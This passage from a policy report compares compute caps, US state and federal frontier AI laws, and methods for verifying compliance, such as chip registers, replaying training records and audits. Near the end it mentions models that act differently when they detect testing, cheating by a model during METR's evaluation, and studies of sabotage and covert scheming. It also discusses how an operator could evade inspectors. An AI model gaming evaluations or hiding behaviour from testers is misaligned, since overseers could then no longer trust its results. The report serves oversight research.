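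Much of the remaining gain came from methods that help more as training runs grow. The transformer, for example, reached one level of performance with about an eighth of the compute needed by the older design it replaced, and a higher level with about a twenty-ninth. If developers got much of their efficiency by using old ideas at ever larger scale, a cap would prevent further gains of that kind. A gain of 100 times over eleven years is only about 1.5 times a year, and at that rate developers under a fixed cap would need more than five years to reach ten times the effective compute.

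This is a serious reply to the claim that caps quickly become useless, but the evidence for it is limited. Gundlach and colleagues trained very small models and extrapolated to vastly larger training runs. They also did not test improvements in training data or post-training. Epoch AI notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Gains from better data would continue under a cap.

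### Keeping a cap effective

A government could lower the cap each year to offset efficiency gains. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, the treaty's cap would have to fall in 2.6 years from 10²⁴ operations to 10²², the size below which the treaty leaves runs unmonitored. As the cap fell, inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips.

The government would also need to know how fast to lower the cap. If it assumed threefold annual growth and the true rate was tenfold, the permitted effective compute would still more than triple every year. If it overestimated growth, it would ban training runs that pose no new danger. Measuring capabilities directly could help. In simulations, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38 percent of simulations in which the pace had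 not changed. It is reliable enough to justify starting an investigation, but not to justify changing the law automatically.

Limits on research, like those in the draft treaty, act on the source of the problem. They may matter more as AI takes over research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that people could automate the search for better algorithms relatively early, and efficiency might then grow faster than any past estimate. Amodei's proposed waiting period would slow this somewhat by keeping the newest models out of capability research for a time. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that important gains appear only at large scale, a compute cap may itself restrict some research, because developers could not run the experiments needed to find those gains.

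Limits on chip production would reduce the number of experiments that developers can run and prevent a large overhang, but they would not stop a developer from training a better model on the chips it already has. The right combination of limits depends on how long the slowdown has to last. A fixed cap might be enough for a delay of a year or two if efficiency grows near the low end of the estimates. It would not be enough for the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind, since even growth of 1.5 times a year compounds to a 58-fold gain in ten years.

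## Why enacted laws set minimums and disclosure duties

Neither the European Union nor any American state has enacted a compute cap. Their frontier AI laws use training compute only as a trigger for other duties, most of which are disclosure rules. The European law also contains a safety floor. None of the laws limits pace.

### What four laws require

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, the first state statute specifically about frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier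 AI Safety Law* (2026).

The New York column below comes from the amended statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois column comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version printed before the governor signed it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same penalties and audit start date for the signed law.

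| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes "systemic risk" | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Every provider of such a model | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Disclosure duties | Keep technical documentation for regulators; report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit |
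| Duties that set a level of safety | Reduce systemic risks; keep "adequate" cybersecurity | None set by the state, but large developers must follow their own frameworks | Same as California | Same as California |
| Highest main penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
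| Power to stop a model | The European Commission can require its withdrawal from the EU market | None | None | None |
| Limit on pace | None | None | None | None |

Under the EU law, the provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks it finds. The Act sets no figure for how much risk may remain. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Act's July 2025 code of practice promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they write themselves. But the Commission can disagree with that judgment and can fine a company that refuses to withdraw a model. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the highest fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

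### Standards that companies write for themselves

The laws in the three states create a kind of safety floor, but each company decides how high to set its own. Its framework must explain how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages internal use. The law then requires the company to follow its framework. If a framework rules out releasing a model that can help make a biological weapon, it becomes illegal for that company to release one.

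The company can also weaken its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. A developer whose new model failed its own test could therefore weaken the test, release the model and publish its justification a few weeks later. OpenAI's policy that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a risky system would be lawful in all three states, as long as the company was open about it. The laws penalize broken promises and misleading statements, which makes corner-cutting easier to see but leaves most of the reward for it in place.

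Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring a yearly outside audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call a significant extra step in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor sees unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to verification. But the auditor verifies only whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework, so a company that faithfully followed a lax framework would pass. The audit also would not resolve Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic has one framework for California and another as its real policy, because the auditor would check the framework the law requires.

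The duty to report incidents is narrow. In New York and Illinois, the theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Both laws, like Anthropic's proposed framework, also exempt deception in tests designed to elicit it. OpenAI therefore probably wouldn't have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody.

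Both states bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and neither law lets officials reject it because a model is unsafe. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

### The veto of SB 1047

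California's legislature first tried to set a safety floor. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

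Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if the model was not used in a risky setting. He wanted evidence-based rules that could adapt as the technology changed. But he did not reject safety floors in principle, and he wrote that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

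Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It kept the size threshold that Newsom had criticised and dropped the ban on unreasonable risk. His objection to measuring danger by size therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although a crude threshold does less harm when the duties attached to it are light. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged the problem with the threshold, writing that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

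Between SB 1047 and SB 53, experts whom Newsom had asked for advice published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53's findings cite the report. An analysis for the California Legislature (2025) lists the bill's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also backed SB 1047, so some supporters of a safety floor evidently preferred a disclosure rule to another veto.

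### What New York took out

The RAISE Act lost its safety floor after the legislature had passed it. The June 2025 version prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

At this stage, a New York governor can agree to sign a bill in exchange for a promise from legislative leaders to pass a second bill with the changes the governor wants. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had changed roughly one in seven bills this way. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), she signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and the bill amending it on March 27, 2026.

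The second bill repealed the original article. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) found that California's wording had replaced much of the text. The ban on unreasonable risk disappeared, the highest fines fell by 90 percent, and the definition of a reportable incident narrowed. The earlier definition, which National Law Review sets out, included the escape of model weights, a critical failure of a model's controls, and unauthorised use. An incident had to show an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be injured. OpenAI might well have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under that definition.

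New York kept some provisions that California lacks. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules. Hochul presented the law's similarity to California's as an advantage, saying it gave the country's leading technology states a common benchmark while the federal government did nothing.

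### Reasons on the record and reasons inferred

Uncertainty about the risks is the best-documented reason for choosing disclosure. Newsom gave it in 2024, and Amodei gave it in 2026 when he explained why Anthropic had once preferred disclosure laws. The New York legislators also found that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that the information was inconsistent and sometimes insufficient. They set out to make this practice compulsory and uniform. This probably also reduced opposition, since the law required little that the largest companies were not already doing, but the legislators don't mention that in their findings.

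The companies' positions are public, but their influence is harder to establish. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic thought the final version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and endorsed SB 53 the following year. In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he clearly had the industry in mind, but he did not say that its opposition was decisive. The Illinois legislature passed the audits even though they remained contentious among some industry groups, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*.

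A state has limited power over AI training outside its borders. The New York and Illinois laws apply only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If New York banned large training runs, a company could train in Texas, and New York could then do little except keep the model off its own market. States have some freedom to regulate what they let in. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers raise most of those pigs outside California. A state law against training in another state would be much harder to defend in court. Legislators may have kept to disclosure partly for this reason, though that is an inference, and the reason applies less to California, where several of the main developers are based.

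Fear of losing to China comes up mainly in the federal debate. When Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, backed a national standard in June 2026, she warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws," according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

The European Union faced similar pressure and kept a safety floor. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The final AI Act did not leave the most capable models to self-regulation. Europe had fewer leading developers to lose, and the Act grew out of EU product-safety law, which already lets officials withdraw dangerous goods. These factors probably made a floor easier to accept, though neither has been proven to be a cause.

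This history explains why American states chose disclosure over safety floors. It is much weaker evidence that they considered and rejected pace limits, because neither SB 1047 nor the first RAISE Act contained any.

### The case against any mandatory rule

President Trump's administration opposes both kinds of rule. Its legislative framework of March 2026 rejected a new federal AI regulator and favoured existing agencies and industry-led standards, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). It also asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" or work against American dominance in AI. Republicans had already tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill in July 2025.

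Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the order also told Commerce to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states with laws it considered onerous. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, so the threat evidently did not stop her, though it may have affected the terms.

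The administration's allies gave their reasons more fully in September 2026, after the warnings from AI companies. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the fear of human extinction was overstated. He said companies could police themselves and slow down if they wanted to, while a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and said the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

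The government has power over AI companies, as it showed in June when it used export controls against Anthropic. Existing agencies know their own fields, and an early rule can miss the real danger.

But Johnson's argument about China counts against a moratorium but hardly against a disclosure rule, because a company required to publish its safety plan and report accidents can keep training. His faith in self-regulation also conflicts with the AI company employees' July letter about competitive pressure. If its signatories are right, that pressure may keep a company from slowing down even when it wants to.

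The administration's alternative is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reports that it is legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding."

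On paper, the accord calls for an outside auditor earlier than Illinois does, and it covers companies in every state. Its weakness is enforcement. In the model by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, voluntary promises made companies safer because those that broke them faced a sanction. Under the accord, a company that dismissed its auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. That may be enough while the president cares about the issue, but he has also called it a hoax.

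### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan began with a broader proposal, the June 2026 draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which required audits every six months and froze state regulation of AI development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) reports that Lieu and other Democrats on a House AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue."

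The FRONTIER Act, introduced the next month, made audits yearly and narrowed the preemption to transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets of the preemption. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the auditing group AVERI called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but wanted further improvements. Americans for Responsible Innovation took a similar view in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

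The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stricter in several ways than the laws it would displace. It counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify. Houchin, a co-sponsor, cited the break-in as the kind of event that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors," according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

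The bill also places heavier demands on the outside verifiers who would assess the largest developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts the number of such developers at roughly five. A would-be verifier must submit the tests and methods it intends to use, and an official must find every part of the plan adequate before granting a licence. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. The risk of losing the licence gives verifiers a reason to be strict, which they need because each developer hires its own.

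The licensing rules leave the hard problem of proposing tests to the verifiers instead of Congress. If no applicant has an adequate method for judging loss of control, the official must either refuse every licence or accept a poor test. Khan makes a related criticism of OpenAI's plan for a federal framework, whose evaluations and certified assessors do not yet exist and may take years to build.

The official may adjust the Act's coverage by raising the compute threshold but not by lowering it. One estimate suggests that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year. If so, a year from now a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and the new model would fall outside the Act. A one-way threshold keeps regulation from expanding to small developers, but its coverage shrinks as algorithms improve.

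The bill's strongest provision is the Commerce Secretary's emergency power, a conditional halt. Defying an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. This power would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and a future government would need evidence of that risk to use it.

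### The November changes and the new Congress

Besides switching to floor preemption, Trahan's November 2026 outline would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties on recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues' summary of a Politico report. Broadband Breakfast noted on November 26 that Trahan had not published the text of the new version.

The duties on recursive self-improvement would require companies to disclose information about their pace. An auditor might check how much of a company's research its models carry out, or how soon it uses each new model to develop the next. The audits would not limit the company's pace, but a regulator could not enforce Amodei's proposed waiting period without records of this kind, so the audits could help make a later limit possible.

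Auditors would first need the accepted metric that Khan found missing. A separate bipartisan bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology track how far AI systems can improve AI. The office of Rep. George Whitesides describes the bill as a direct response to the employees' July letter.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice. But these majorities are too small to pass strict rules easily. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need at least four Republican votes. Trump can veto any bill until January 2029. If every member voted, a united Democratic Party would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the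 Senate to override him.

A mandatory law in the next two years probably needs Trump's signature or the support of many Republicans over his opposition. This favours disclosure and testing over Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, and perhaps over a strict safety floor. Some Republicans are open to binding rules. Senator Josh Hawley has a bill with Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would create a federal programme to test advanced AI, and Senator Thom Tillis, who is retiring, suggested that Congress might write some of the industry's own standards into law.

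States may move faster, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. If several of them copy Illinois or go beyond it, AI companies will have a stronger reason to accept a federal law, though they will also push harder for one that overrides state laws.

### A step towards stricter rules, or a substitute?

Trahan said in September that her bill should "just be the start." The state laws give some support to that view. California required publication in 2025, New York then shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois added audits. New York's new office must publish a yearly report from January 2028 with any changes it recommends, and Illinois officials must do the same from 2029.

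New York's experience also supports the opposite view, that a weak law in one state can limit what the next state requires. New York's legislature passed a safety floor, and the governor replaced it with a disclosure rule copied from California's SB 53, which a leading developer supported. Without SB 53, she would have had to negotiate a new text, and the floor might have survived in some form.

In American drug law, a disclosure duty eventually led to a safety floor. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 required medicine labels to list certain dangerous ingredients, such as morphine and alcohol, but did not require sellers to test their products. Congress did not require evidence of safety before sale until 1938, after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people.

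A mild national rule can also keep states from trying something stricter, as happened with cigarettes. In 1965 Congress required a health warning on every packet and barred states from requiring a different one. Manufacturers later argued in court that the warnings showed smokers had known the risk. The federal government did not gain broad power to regulate what went into cigarettes until 2009. Tobacco differs from AI in many ways, including the tobacco industry's long campaign to deny the evidence.

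Preemption is therefore a large part of the answer for AI. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding requirements on the three subjects it covers, so any further requirements on them would have to come from Congress, which has yet to pass its first frontier safety law. Trahan's November version would leave states free to go further. Existing state laws already reduce the problem that supporters of a single standard raise, which is that companies would then face fifty sets of rules. Illinois will treat a developer as complying with its Act if the developer follows a federal rule at least as strict on reporting and audits. New York's office may accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

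The other condition is that disclosure produces evidence that legislators can use. Incident reports in New York and Illinois are exempt from public records requests, and the yearly summaries will leave out companies' names. If the definition of an incident excludes most escapes and near misses, the summaries may show very few incidents, and opponents of a safety floor could cite them as proof that it is unnecessary. New York's office can correct some of this by adding reporting requirements under its rulemaking power, but only a new act of the legislature could restore the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

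## Checking compliance: compute caps compared with safety standards

State disclosure laws rely mostly on what companies report about themselves. A stricter rule gives a company more reason to hide something, so somebody has to check its reports. Supporters of compute caps often argue that caps are easier to check than safety standards, because an inspector can count operations, while deciding whether a model is safe requires judgment.

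Counting the compute used in a training run is easier once the inspector has a complete and accurate record of the run. Most of the work is getting that record and making sure nobody has trained another model elsewhere.

### What an inspector has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the work into four parts. A company or a government first declares its large computing clusters and what it ran on them. The inspector must then establish that:

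1. the declared work happened as described;
2. the work, as described, obeyed the rule;
3. the declared clusters did no other large-scale work;
4. nobody has an undeclared cluster large enough to break the rule.

The second part is arithmetic under a compute cap, but it is the hardest part under a safety standard, because the inspector has to decide whether the developer's tests were adequate, its safeguards work, and its argument for the model's safety is sound.

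The other three parts still apply under a safety standard. If the law covers models that a company uses only internally, the inspector has to know that the company has declared all of them. A standard that broad needs the same accounting as a cap, plus the judgement. A standard for models on public sale needs much less, because the regulator can see the product and ask for its test results.

A determined cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false records but only 20 percent of hidden clusters, their chance of catching a well-informed cheat is about 20 percent.

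Baker and colleagues have in mind a state determined to conceal a violation. A regulator checking companies in its own country has an easier job, because it can demand documents, search offices and prosecute people who lie. The more elaborate methods are mainly for countries that don't trust each other.

### From chip registers to inspections

A chip register lists who owns which AI chips and where they are. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could record new ones as they leave the factory. Chips already sold are harder to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes combining supply-chain records, compulsory reporting by owners and intelligence work to locate them. No worldwide register exists yet, and even a perfect one would not show how owners used their chips.

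Electricity meters and satellite images can already reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. Sensors attached to the servers could give a better estimate of how much computing the chips did, which an inspector could compare with the declared total. Engineers still have to develop suitable sensors and learn how to interpret the readings.

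Records of a training run can show what the chips computed. A developer saves copies of the model as training proceeds, along with the code and data. An inspector picks short stretches of the run at random, repeats the computation from one saved copy, and checks that it produces the next saved copy. Repeating 1 percent of a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 29 H100 chips 100 days, which is affordable.

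Random checks usually catch large falsifications but often miss small ones. If a developer has falsified 5 percent of a long record, sixty random checks would hit at least one false stretch about 95 percent of the time. If only 0.5 percent is false, the same checks would find one about 26 percent of the time. Researchers also need better ways to recognise code and data that someone has designed to pass the check.

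Training records contain a company's most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggest running the checks on a secured cluster that both sides have examined and that can output little more than a verdict. Another option is Confidential Computing, a security feature of some AI chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic. Existing versions would probably not withstand an attack by a capable state.

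On-site inspectors can count chips and look for signs of tampering. The draft treaty would give them continuous physical access to monitored chips until the chips could reliably report on their own use. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, and the host may not refuse. No member has made such a demand, perhaps because it amounts to an accusation. A similar clause in an AI treaty might therefore achieve little without routine visits.

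People who work on a secret project may also reveal it. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence gathering need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues think they could provide some assurance with little preparation. One model for rewarding informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. How well this would work against a state depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

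Several imperfect methods can work well together. If three methods each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, and they failed for unrelated reasons, the combined chance would be about 88 percent. But whistleblowing and interviews probably fail together, because neither works when the staff is small and loyal. The technical methods would add more protection, but in July 2025 Baker and colleagues expected that cheats could get round them until researchers made substantial progress. A year later, researchers still had significant work to do on checking how chips are used.

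### How a lower cap changes the search

In training, an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ over 100 days. A 100-day training run of 10²⁵ operations therefore needs about 2,900 chips. With cooling and other equipment, the chips draw about 4 megawatts, roughly as much as 3,000 American homes.

| Operations in the run | Where the figure appears | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | Price of the chips | Share of a site with 100,000 chips |
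|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | Trigger in the FRONTIER Act | 29,000 | 40 MW | $900 million | 29% |
| 10²⁵ | Pause in the Sanders bill | 2,900 | 4 MW | $90 million | 2.9% |
| 10²⁴ | Cap in the draft treaty | 290 | 0.4 MW | $9 million | 0.29% |

The prices are based on the treaty drafters' figure of about $500,000 for sixteen chips. The drafters also assume that each chip works about two and a half times as fast as assumed in the table, which would divide every chip count by the same factor and make the search harder.

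Even if inspectors accounted for 99.9 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates exist, 20,000 would still be missing. Those chips could not complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, but they could complete six runs of 10²⁵ at once, or 69 runs of 10²⁴. They would probably belong to many owners, which makes the danger smaller than if one owner held them all, but a low cap still requires a much more complete register than a high one.

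A small run is also harder to detect inside a known site. Suppose sensors can measure a site's total computing to within 2 percent. At a site with 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁵ operations would use 2.9 percent of capacity and show up in the readings, but a run of 10²⁴ would be well within the margin of error.

A cheat who spreads a run of 10²⁴ operations over a year needs even less hardware, about 80 chips drawing 0.11 megawatts. Many ordinary buildings draw more power than that.

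Baker and colleagues designed their methods for computing that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. A run of 10²⁵ operations is at the lower end of that range, and the draft treaty's cap is well below the range. The treaty compensates by limiting unmonitored clusters to sixteen chips, which in practice would subject university departments and small companies to inspection as well as AI laboratories.

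Baker and colleagues expect the sensors to miss small-scale use of a frontier model, and they expect too few people to know about it for whistleblowing to be dependable. They have more hope for security features built into the chips and for devices that intercept data passing between chips. The same reasoning applies to small training runs, so a low compute cap would depend most on methods that are still under development.

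The problem also grows with time, because as factories make more and better chips, a forbidden run needs a smaller share of the world's supply. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can prevent violations of a fixed limit indefinitely. They see it mainly as a way to watch the most advanced systems and gain time to prepare defences before others can copy those systems. That suits a temporary slowdown much better than a halt lasting decades.

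Uncertainty about what is dangerous gives supporters of caps a reason to set them low, but low caps are hard to check. A cap of 10²⁶ operations could probably work today within one country, using company records and ordinary investigations. A cap of 10²⁴ between rival powers could not yet give either side much confidence that the other is complying.

### What a correct count leaves out

Even a perfect count of compute would only show that a company had obeyed the cap. Baker and colleagues point out that someone still has to establish whether the cap limits the danger, and that better algorithms make any fixed cap a worse guide each year. They make the same point about rules based on a model's score on a particular test.

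An inspector also has to know which kinds of work to count. The draft treaty would first separate training new models from using existing ones. Reinforcement learning blurs that distinction because the model spends a large part of its training producing answers, much as it does for customers. Data centres also run weather forecasts and scientific simulations on the same kinds of chips. A dishonest operator could report one kind of work as another, so the inspector needs evidence beyond the operator's description.

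Software can classify computing jobs by their patterns of power and memory use, but when violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose inspectors screen 10,000 jobs a month, of which ten are illegal. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the legal jobs would also raise about 100 false alarms. Baker and colleagues recommend responding in stages, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation and, if necessary, a temporary shutdown of the cluster. This avoids punishing innocent operators but gives guilty ones more time before any shutdown.

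Inspectors would also like to ignore small clusters, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how they might exclude sites based on the number and type of chips. But such an exclusion might become unsafe in a few years, because progress in training one model across many locations may make these sites useful in combination.

Inspectors cannot enforce some pace limits by counting chips. Amodei's proposed waiting period, for example, exempts safety research, so they would have to know which model did each piece of work and what the work was for. An inspector who monitored only one model could also overestimate a slowdown, because a developer may assign more chips to other models. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, the number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by about 59 percent in the following week, according to Help Net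 Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The number assigned to other classes rose by about 17 percent, which made up for most of the fall.

### Limits on research

Limits on AI research are harder to check than a compute cap or most parts of a safety standard. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how governments might check such limits and is uncertain how easy it would be.

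The main reason for doubt is that useful research can require very little computing capacity. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For about half of these innovations, the developers needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Eight of these chips cost about $250,000, fit in a single server, and use about 11 kilowatts at the rate in the worked example, similar to a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such server in the world.

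Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers have to test new ideas at scale, where inspectors are more likely to notice. Scher proposes that anyone who trains a model on a monitored cluster submit the code, which automated tools would search for unfamiliar methods. This would prevent a team that discovered a method on a hidden server from using it openly on a large cluster, though the team could still use it on a hidden cluster if it had one.

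Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies seem best for finding secret projects. For known laboratories, he favours automated review of code and of the tasks people give to AI models. Other, much more invasive options include monitoring software on researchers' computers, secure offices without personal devices, and lie detectors, whose reliability scientists have not established. Scher warns that governments could use some of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate science.

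The spread of automated research would weaken the best method available now, which relies on informants. A secret project that employs hundreds of people has hundreds of potential informants, while one that relies on AI agents may have only a few. Inspectors would then depend on finding the chips, and running a capable model takes far fewer of them than training it. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem. The one advantage is that watching AI agents closely raises fewer moral and legal objections than watching people closely.

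A research ban could still slow AI even if compliance can't be fully verified, because most companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal work. Scher informally guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. That might satisfy a government that wants a slowdown, but it would not reassure one that fears its rival is doing the remaining research in secret.

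### How reliable audits are

Some requirements in a safety standard are as easy to check as a chip count. An inspector can see whether a company encrypts its model weights, whether monitoring software ran throughout a training run, and whether a test environment is connected to the internet. But the inspector has to use judgement to decide whether the monitoring software would have detected anything important.

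Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, and results can depend heavily on the evaluator's choices. When METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating by the model. Two competent evaluators could therefore place the same model on opposite sides of a legal threshold. A law could reduce this problem by prescribing the method, but it might lock in a poor one.

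METR also discloses in its note on the evaluation that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text before publication. This doesn't prove that they changed the findings, but a regulator would be very unlikely to accept a financial audit report that needed the audited company's approval.

An outside reviewer can also assess the developer's whole argument. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy and other material from the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a different report, notes that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how its staff used the model. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work with Anthropic and tried to mark where it affected the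 conclusions. Readers could not check those conclusions themselves, but they had METR's assessment as well as Anthropic's.

Evaluators can also compare companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. A common procedure like this is close to what a legal standard would need, but all four companies volunteered, and a law would also have to deal with a company that refused.

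OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessment as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence about them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls for a more demanding test, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims and publish what they find. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, warns that evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

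### Embedded evaluators in practice

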